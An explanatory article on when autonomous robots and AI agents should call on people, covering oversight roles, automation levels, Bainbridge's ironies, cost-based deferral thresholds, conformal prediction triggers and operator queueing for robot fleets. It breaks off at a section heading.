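# When autonomous AI systems call on people: escalation, dependence and human oversight

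## What it means for an autonomous system to call on a person

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person directing every step. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless taxis and software agents (programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions on a computer), all of which still rely on people for some of their work. A call is a system's request to a person for an answer, permission or physical work. Escalation means passing a decision or task from the machine to a person because a rule or an estimate indicates that the machine should not continue alone. Researchers studied such handovers in industrial plants, cockpits and undersea vehicles decades before anyone built a software agent, and much of what they learned still applies.

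Amazon's Robin robots pick parcels from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt and place them on mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes two main ways a pick can fail: the robot finds no suitable grip, perhaps because the parcel is out of reach, or it lifts the parcel and then drops it. If further attempts also fail, a person has to move the parcel by hand.

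A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, may stop before running a command that deletes files and show an approval prompt, a message asking the user to allow that one action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such requests make the user the agent's overseer as well.

Meta's personal assistant Muse calls American businesses to book appointments and collect quotes. During an internal test, an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised that the caller was automated, according to *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam, September 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. Meta has since let Muse pass some requests to a hired person, who makes the call and completes the task.

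The parcel is a call for physical work and the command is a call for permission. The telephone call is closest to physical work, because Muse lacked a human voice in the insurance case. Other calls are for judgement. Researchers at the University of Maryland programmed a Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, to estimate its chances of completing a task and to call a person when the estimate was low. IEEE Spectrum's *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help* describes how the person then offers a few tips through a remote interface and the robot does the work itself. The same exception, meaning a situation that an automated process cannot resolve alone, can lead to a call for judgement or for physical work. When the gripper cannot pick up a parcel, the call is for judgement if a remote worker marks a better place to grip on a camera image, and for physical work if someone has to walk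 over to it.

Permission is different because the machine could usually carry on without it. The coding agent is able to delete the files, while the robot at the conveyor belt has run out of options. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its framework on this point. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a decision separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy.

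### Who answers, and with what power

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, stop or reverse what an automated system does. Most calls give the person little of this ability. The worker who retrieves the parcel has no say in how the robot chooses its grips, and Muse's hired caller sees only one errand and cannot tell whether the user's request made sense. The Baxter's helper has some influence, but only over the question the robot asked. The coding agent's user can refuse a command, but this is oversight only if the user can work out what the command will do, has time to do so, and checks before approving it.

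People who work with autonomous systems can have several roles. A supervisor watches one or more machines and can step in whether or not a call arrives. An approver decides about a single action when a prompt appears. A fallback operator repairs or completes what the machine could not finish. A hired hand does a piece of work at the machine's request, usually without seeing the rest of the task. The person held responsible has to answer for the result, and may be any of the others or a manager who has never used the system.

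The last role causes the most trouble, because a person can hold it without any of the powers that would justify it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine kinds of role that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human in an automated process. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, providing someone to hold accountable, and being what they call a "warm body". If a rule doesn't specify the role, the organisation may fill it with whoever is cheapest, and a person placed there to absorb blame may be unable to correct anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern from computer science. It classifies many failures that are outside the human's control, and warns that the law may end up "scapegoating" the person on duty.

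### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of automation

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers usually describe these roles by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle of steps that ends in a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the terms for robotic weapons, and others still cite its definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The first two differ in practice when the person does nothing. A coding agent with its user in the loop waits for approval, so it stops if the user doesn't respond. If the user is instead on the loop, watching and able to stop it, the same agent carries on.

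Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on what counts as the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the human must contribute, and that it hides the people who designed and configured the system. The article proposes that the American military judge its targeting systems by meaningful human control instead. DiNapoli accepts the term for a single, isolated decision with clear boundaries. An approval prompt is about as close to that as real systems come.

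Scales of automation offer finer distinctions. Researchers still use a ten-level scale that originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it does the whole job and informs the person only if its program determines that it should.

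A single scale of automation cannot describe a system that is advanced in one respect and helpless in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In Muse's telephone errands, for example, the assistant takes the request and decides that somebody must ring the insurer, and then a person makes the call. This reverses what people expected, which was to keep control of the decisions and have the machine relieve them of the work.

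For software agents, Feng and colleagues replaced the ladder of machine abilities with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, and the observer can only monitor. Later works that adopt the scale define the approver differently. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent needs the approver only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the approver gives approval in specified risk scenarios. The difference matters because an agent built to the first description would call on a person when stuck but would never ask before taking a harmful action it was able to perform.

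### Bainbridge's argument

All these schemes assume that the person called on can do what the call requires. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case for doubting this. The paper is mainly about process industries, where operators in a control room run a continuous physical process, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them or because they make a sensible job together. The two tasks are monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or fetching someone more experienced.

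Taking over a process from an automatic system requires practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this kind decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring the automatic system may have become a beginner again. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

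A person taking over also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people develop by using that knowledge and seeing the results; classroom teaching without practice does not stick. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The second is a current sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop it. Someone called in by an alarm does not have that time and has to make the first decisions with very little information.

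Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless, though it looks like the easier duty. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can monitor the plant instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than an operator does. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

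Bainbridge called the job that remains "very boring but very responsible". The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, also from 1983, described how automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training people to intervene.

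The paper reports no experiment of its own and bases its argument on other people's studies. It provides better support for the decay of unused skill than for any claim about how often takeovers go wrong. Bainbridge also noted an exception that matters for robot fleets: where alarms are frequent throughout the day, operators get plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process as part of their normal work. A fallback operator who handles robot calls all shift is in that position, and ought to stay in practice at the common problems. However, the operator still starts each call without having followed what that particular machine has been doing.

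Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators where that was impossible. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of masking a growing fault. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended that the system do so automatically, so that no one has to take over.

### Two dependences

Autonomous systems depend on people who can step in when they fail. According to 2019 press reports that Shivam cites, when Google put its telephone system Duplex into use, human callers began about a quarter of the calls, and a person had to intervene in 15 per cent of those the AI began. People were therefore involved in roughly 36 per cent of all calls. IEEE Spectrum explains such figures by arguing that the last few per cent of tasks can be as hard to automate as all the rest together. Sometimes an agent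 needs a person simply because it lacks a password that only its user knows.

People also come to depend on machines, and this is harder to see. A company can count how much its robots need their helpers, because every rescue leaves a record and a cost, but nobody logs an operator's gradual loss of the ability to do without the robot. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper rests partly on early findings and on users' own accounts. It also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it doesn't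 show that adaptation will fail.

The two dependences conflict, because as a machine improves, it calls less often, its helpers get less practice, and the remaining calls are the difficult ones. A developer can counter this by having the system ask more often than it needs to, which is possible because autonomy is partly a design choice. But frequent prompts cause what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. So it matters a great deal when a system asks and whom it asks.

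Several kinds of evidence help explain how autonomous systems call on people, and each has limits. Researchers can use decision theory to calculate exactly when a machine should ask for help and how many machines one person can serve, but somebody has to supply the costs and probabilities. Tests of robots and agents measure whether they ask at the right time, but only on tasks the testers chose. Experiments on people can isolate what causes them to miss an error, but seldom cover the months in which skills decay. Field reports, company records and workers' accounts come from real operations, but companies select what they publish and workers see only their own part. Accident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail but provide little evidence of how common they are. Design research and law deal with what the person who answers the call ought to have, which may differ greatly from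 what that person gets.

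## Theory: when a single system should ask for help

A robot that can ask one person for help may make a mistake if it acts alone. If it asks, it uses the person's time, and the person may also make a mistake. According to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the robot should ask when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the expected loss from the person's errors plus the value of the time it uses.

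Let p be the probability that the robot's best choice is right, C the cost of a mistake, k the cost of a call and e the probability that the person gets it wrong. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and asking has an expected cost of k + e × C. Acting alone is the more expensive option when

p < 1 − e − k/C

The right-hand side is the threshold. Below it the robot should ask, and above it the robot should carry on.

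### A worked example

Suppose a mis-pick costs 20, a call costs 0.50 and the person is wrong 2% of the time. Then k/C is 0.025 and the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.025 = 0.955, so the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below 95.5%. If tiredness raises the person's error rate to 10%, the threshold falls to 87.5%.

| Robot's confidence | Expected cost of acting alone | Asking a fresh person (2% error) | Asking a tired person (10% error) |
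|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 95.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 87.5% | 2.50 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.90 | 2.50 |

At 90% confidence, a call to the fresh person saves 1.10 on average, while a call to the tired person loses 0.50. This is why a robot should ask a less reliable helper less often. A call replaces the robot's chance of error with the person's, so it gains nothing when the person is just as likely to be wrong.

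Under this rule, the threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do, but never above 1 − e, the person's accuracy. If the person errs 2% of the time, a robot that is 99% sure should not hand over the decision, even when a mistake would be ruinous, because the person is twice as likely to make one.

That conclusion holds only if the person's answer replaces the robot's. When the robot asks for permission instead, it has already proposed an action, and the person can only allow or refuse it. The value of asking then depends on the catch rate, r, which is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. If the reviewer never refuses a good action, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × r × C exceeds k, or equivalently when the robot's confidence p is below 1 − k/(r × C). With the values above, a reviewer who stops half of the wrong actions is worth asking below 95% confidence, and one who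 stops a tenth of them only below 75%. A person who approves everything without examining it (a rubber stamp) has a catch rate of zero and is never worth asking.

### The reject option

The rule goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, to correct recognition and to rejections, in which the machine declines to name a character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − c, where c is the weight of a rejection as a fraction of the weight of an error. The threshold in the worked example has this form, with c equal to e + k/C, or 0.045.

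To follow the rule, a machine only needs to determine whether an option's probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-way choice with c = 0.2, where the machine answers if either option has a probability above 0.8. It gives the same answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

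The 1970 paper also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate alone. If a developer raises the threshold slightly, the newly rejected cases are those that were right at the threshold, so the threshold gives their chance of error. Adding up the expected errors from successive small increases gives the total error rate without checking any cases against the right answers.

All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. A parcel robot that is overconfident about soft bags but not about boxes could then have a stricter threshold for bags. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates Chow's rule as a limit on the distance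 between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The limit is lower for cases that would be uncertain even for a perfect model, because they leave less room for the model's own error. This limit is hard to apply in practice because a working robot has no access to the true probabilities.

### Mixed initiative

Chow's machine could only answer or decline. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) dealt with software that could also start a conversation. "Mixed initiative" means that either the user or the program may take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail in Microsoft Outlook and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages used the text of each e-mail to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help.

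Horvitz assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acts and whether the user wanted it to. Letting the program ask the user adds two more outcomes. The program then picks whichever of acting, not acting or asking has the highest expected value.

As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.5 if the user wants it and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because the user always gets the right result but the interruption subtracts 0.1. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 20%, acting is best above 90%, and asking is best in between. If the user is deep in other work and an interruption subtracts 0.3, asking is best only between 60% and 70%. If an interruption subtracts more than one third, the program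 should never ask. It should act if the probability is above two thirds and otherwise do nothing.

LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or simply set the two thresholds. Horvitz pointed out that setting a threshold directly implies a set of values, whether or not the user has thought about them. Working out those implied values is a useful check on real systems. For example, if a warehouse manager sets a picking robot to ask for help when its confidence is below 99%, and each call costs 0.50 and the helper never errs, the manager is treating a mis-pick as if it cost 50.

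If the user did not answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted the service, and then withdrew the question. Withdrawing is a reasonable default for a calendar entry the user may not want. But a robot holding a parcel over a conveyor belt has to do something with the parcel even if nobody answers, so the delay in waiting for a busy person becomes one of the disadvantages of asking.

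LookOut also differs from a warehouse in that the same person bore the burden of each interruption and received the benefit. When a warehouse robot calls a fallback operator, the employer gets the benefit and the operator bears much of the burden. An employer who counts only wages in k will set the threshold too high, and the robots will make more calls than they would if k included the operator's burden.

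### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, but real helpers are better at some cases than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which accounts for this variation. The paper proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the helper's expected loss is the same on every case. In its example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under a reject option, the model would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

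The system has two parts, a model that produces answers and a deferral rule that decides whether the model or the person answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train both to minimise one quantity. For a case x with right answer y, let h(x) be the model's answer and m the person's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The joint objective, with a charge for calls included, is

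L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) ]

Here E is the average over cases, 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and c(x) is the cost of a call relative to a mistake. In each case, the best rule defers when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's chance of error plus c(x). This is the cost-of-asking rule, except that e now depends on the case.

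This objective is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more answer. During training, the substitute rewards the model for choosing the right answer, and also for choosing "defer" whenever the person was right. They prove that minimising the substitute leads to the same decisions as minimising the original, provided the model is flexible enough.

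Training a model jointly with its rule for deferring to a person can work better than training the most accurate model possible and adding a threshold afterwards. A model trained alone uses its limited capacity on cases that the person will end up handling. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. The person is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line works. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. Adding a threshold later does not help because it does not move the line. A jointly trained model fits the smaller group well and defers the larger one to the person. In 200 simulated problems of a similar kind, joint training beat the two-stage method by 6.4 percentage points on average.

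Joint training had a smaller advantage on a more realistic test. Mozannar and Sontag used photographs that crowdworkers had labelled, and simulated a typical worker from those labels. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the two-stage method, but it deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%. The comparison did not count the cost of calls. With the costs from the worked example, the extra calls would cost about 0.14 per image and the avoided errors would save 0.24, so joint training would still be the better method. This would no longer be true if a mistake cost 10 instead of 20. On a test with offensive tweets, the two methods were about equally accurate.

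*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) works out how large the gap between joint and two-stage training can be. It measures a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, roughly the largest number of cases the model can label in every possible way. For a model of VC dimension d, there is always some combination of data and helper for which two-stage training is worse by at least 1/(d + 1). That is 10 percentage points when d = 9 and a tenth of a point when d = 999. The gap is at most the deferral rule's VC dimension divided by the model's. Taking the person into account while training a highly flexible model therefore improves results little, though deferring to the person may still improve them a great deal.

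Two-stage training also makes better use of scarce data. Joint training needs cases that the particular person has answered, and few companies have many of those. The two-stage method can train the model on other data and save the person's answers for the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can give a better guarantee when such answers are scarce, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains the two parts separately for this reason. The two-stage method looks like the sensible default for a robot with a large general-purpose model and a few hundred recorded rescues.

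The choice of which cases to hand over can create a larger gap in error rates between groups than either the model or the person would alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the model and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, but it rose to 0.45 when the two-stage method combined them.

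### When the helper changes during the day

These methods assume that the person's strengths are fixed. In the worked example, though, the whole fall from 95.5% to 87.5% comes from the person getting tired, so the robot needs some way to detect this. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes the person's error rate depend on time. Its system learns how accuracy rises and falls over a session, and also receives the results of earlier calls as people verify them.

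They tested it on three image annotators whose accuracy had drifted during real labelling sessions. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the system beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They also tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist. They exaggerated the drift in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains are weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital. In the simulated version of the annotator test, most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. Removing all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points.

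Feedback matters more on an unusual day, but the system learns whether the person is right only when it defers to them. Once it decides that someone is too tired to consult, it stops receiving the evidence that would show they had recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest that the system occasionally consult the person anyway to check.

They also describe work by Zhang and colleagues, from the same year, that models accuracy as a function of how much work the person has already done. If each call makes the next answer slightly worse, k should include that damage, and the robot should save its calls for when they matter most. None of these models includes the option of giving the person a break or asking someone else. They treat the helper as fixed and adjust only the machine, so it decides more on its own just when the person is least able to check it. Mou and colleagues acknowledge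 this risk and recommend that experts keep the power to override the system.

### Conformal prediction as a trigger

The cost-of-asking rule needs a trustworthy probability, but AI models often state confidence figures that do not match how often they are right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, avoids this problem by checking the model's figures against past cases. It produces a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, instead of a single answer with a probability.

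*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The language model lists up to four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each option. The trigger then works as follows.

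1. The developers collect a calibration set, a few hundred situations for which they know the right step. Ren and colleagues use 400.
2. For each situation they compute a score, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right step. A high score means the model gave the right step little credit.
3. They sort the scores and pick a quantile, the value below which a given share of them fall. For a 90% target with 400 situations, this is the 361st score in ascending order, because 401 × 0.9, rounded up, is 361. Call it q.
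4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it calls a person, and shows them the options if there are several.

If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it keeps both options and asks for help. If its confidence is 0.85 for the plastic bowl and 0.10 for the metal one, it keeps only the first option and puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

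The set is guaranteed to contain the right step with a probability of at least 90%, or whatever target the developers chose. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this holds however bad the model is. A poor model produces large sets, so a robot using one would constantly call for help. If the calibration set is too small for the target, the set has to include every option. This happens with 50 situations and a 99% target, because step 3 then requires the 51st score and there are only 50.

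The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases, old and new, would not change their joint probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 401, so it has at most a one in ten chance of landing above the 361st. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also states the guarantee with a symmetry condition that the data must satisfy. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable, but December parcels would not be exchangeable with a calibration set from June if the Christmas packaging is different.

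A robot's own actions can also break the assumption, since each step changes what it sees next. Ren and colleagues handle this by treating a whole task as one case and using the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step in it. The guarantee then covers complete tasks, as long as they come from the same source as the calibration tasks.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of parcels are boxes and 20% are soft bags, and the set contains the right grip for 98% of the boxes but only 58% of the bags, the average is still 90%. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If the robot asks for help in 30% of situations and the person answers 10% of those requests wrongly, a guaranteed success rate of 90% falls to 87%.

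Conformal prediction also differs from the cost-of-asking rule. Developers choose a success rate, and the calculation ignores how burdensome a call is and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose again that q is 0.8, and that the five options have confidences of 0.30, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16. Only one reaches 0.2, so the robot acts, though the model gives that option just a 30% chance of being right. If two options had confidences of 0.78 and 0.21, both would reach 0.2 and the robot would ask. The robot still achieves the chosen success rate on average, but nobody weighing the burden of a call against the harm of a mistake would choose to act in the first case and ask in the second.

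### Fixed triggers

Many systems also have rules that require them to call a person regardless of their confidence. These rules commonly cover irreversible actions, spending above a limit, and requests outside the system's intended scope. In software agents, they are usually part of the harness, the program around the AI model, so they apply even when the model's confidence is high. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval gates and permission policies among the harness's components.

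The case for fixed triggers is that when errors are rare but disastrous, it is hard to verify that an agent is reliable enough to act without asking. Suppose wrongly deleting a customer's database would cost 10,000, asking for permission costs 0.50, and the reviewer stops half of all wrong deletions. The agent should then ask unless it is more than 99.99% likely to be right. To show that it is right that often, its developers would need about 30,000 deletions in a row without an error, and few will ever have such a record. If the agent must always ask before deleting, they don't need to estimate this probability.

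A spending limit caps the loss from a single mistake but doesn't prevent mistakes. It also needs a cap on the running total, because an agent with a limit of 50 per purchase can make twenty purchases of 49. The out-of-scope trigger keeps the system from relying on confidence estimates in cases unlike those used to calibrate them. If a model was calibrated on warehouse parcels, even high confidence about a live animal in a crate means very little.

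Developers combine fixed triggers with confidence thresholds because fixed triggers are crude. A rule that covers every deletion also fires on temporary files, and the needless prompts add to approval fatigue, which lowers the catch rate. Rules also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and can miss even those, as when an agent runs a harmless-looking script that deletes files as a side effect. A confidence threshold can flag an odd case that no rule mentions, such as a familiar box with an unfamiliar bulge. Usually, the system asks for help if any fixed trigger applies or if its confidence is below the threshold.

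### The confident error

A rule that uses only confidence to decide when to ask for help cannot catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. Good calibration, a close match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, limits these errors but does not eliminate them. Suppose a well-calibrated robot makes 1,000 picks, 900 at 99% confidence and 100 at 80%, and asks for help when its confidence is below 95.5%. It asks about the 100, where it would have made 20 mistakes, but makes nine mistakes among the other 900 without asking.

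Bad calibration does more damage. If only 94% of the 900 confident picks are right, the robot makes 54 mistakes, which cost 1,080. Asking about all 900 would have cost 810, or 270 less. The robot loses this money even though it follows its rule perfectly, and nothing in its call log looks unusual.

Conformal prediction partly corrects for overconfidence. If the model was often confidently wrong in the calibration set, the right answers there had low confidence, so the quantile rises and the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. But when the model gives 0.99 to the wrong option and almost nothing to the right one, the set will usually contain only the wrong option, and the robot will act without asking. A 90% guarantee allows the right answer to be missing from the set in up to one case in ten, and it provides no way to tell which cases those are.

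Catching confident errors requires information other than the model's confidence. A scale under the robot can show that it picked up two parcels instead of one. A fixed trigger can stop an irreversible action even when the model is sure about it. A person who can step in without being called may notice something wrong, and Horvitz's principles include giving users an easy way to stop the service themselves. Random checks also help. If the robot in the example asked a person to check a random one in twenty or so of its confident picks, the checks would cost 22.50 per 1,000 picks. After 10,000 picks, a careful checker would have found about 27 mistakes, while the model's stated confidence predicted four or five.

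## Theory: many machines sharing a few people

The cost-of-asking rule treats the cost of a call, k, as fixed, which is reasonable when one robot has one helper. When forty robots share a helper, each call also delays the robots waiting behind it, so k depends on how many others are calling. A robot that applies the rule perfectly to its own situation may then ask more often than is best for the fleet.

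### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can attend to without leaving any of them waiting. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

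fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots a person can help while one robot works alone, and adding 1 for that robot gives the fan-out. If a warehouse robot works for 29 minutes and 15 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of help, its neglect time is 39 times its interaction time, so its fan-out is 40. An ordinary car has a fan-out of about 1, because its driver can hardly look away.

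In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea on people who steered simulated robots through mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could manage, and the researchers measured how many were moving at once. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off and tried again, and 5.1 for robots that planned a path. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. The researchers then used the formula to calculate interaction time from these figures and got about the same value for all three types, as expected with identical controls. The test is indirect because nobody could observe how long a person spent thinking about each robot.

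Interaction time also includes choosing which robot to help and recalling what it was doing, and both probably take longer in a bigger fleet. A high fan-out isn't always good. The simplest robots had a fan-out of 2.5 at their lowest speed and 0.9 at their highest, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something.

The formula assumes perfect timing. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it holds only if robots call one after another and the operator always turns to the right one at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

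fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait in the queue + unnoticed wait) + 1

An unnoticed wait occurs when a vehicle needs help but the operator hasn't noticed. In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Including both kinds of wait lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's support software. One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

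A robot that calls for help should shorten the time its problem goes unnoticed, since the operator doesn't have to spot it. But if the warehouse operator still took 45 seconds on average to get to each call, the corrected fan-out would be about 20 instead of 40. The correction is also partly circular, because the wait depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is supposed to find. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with this directly.

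### Forty robots and one operator

Forty robots that each call every 30 minutes make 80 calls an hour. At 45 seconds each, the calls fill one operator's whole hour. By the fan-out formula this is just manageable, but calls do not arrive at regular intervals. Three robots may call within a minute, and then none for five minutes. The operator cannot use the quiet minutes to answer calls that have not come yet, and has no spare time later to catch up, so the queue tends to grow.

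If robots set difficult parcels aside and keep working, an average of nearly 30 parcels will be waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift. If each robot instead stops until someone helps it, the queue is limited because stopped robots make no new calls, and about five of the forty robots will be standing still at any moment. These figures assume that robots call independently of each other and that call lengths vary in the way call-centre planners usually assume.

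Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to driverless cars. Let N be the number of operators and A the load, meaning the number of operators the calls would keep busy on average. The probability that a call has to wait is

P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

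The average wait is P times the length of a call, divided by N − A. Forty robots have a load of 1. With two operators, X is also 1, so one call in three has to wait and the average wait over all calls is 15 seconds.

| Robots | Operators | Share of time each operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 28 | 1 | 70% | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 36 | 1 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
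| 40 | 1 | 100% | keeps growing |
| 40 | 2 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 40 | 3 | 33% | 2 seconds |

The wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold would limit one operator to 28 of these robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators who share a fleet may also be more effective below their maximum capacity.

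Sharing operators helps too. Two operators who share forty robots are each as busy as one operator with twenty, but the average wait is a third as long because one operator is often free when the other is occupied.

### When one event makes every robot call

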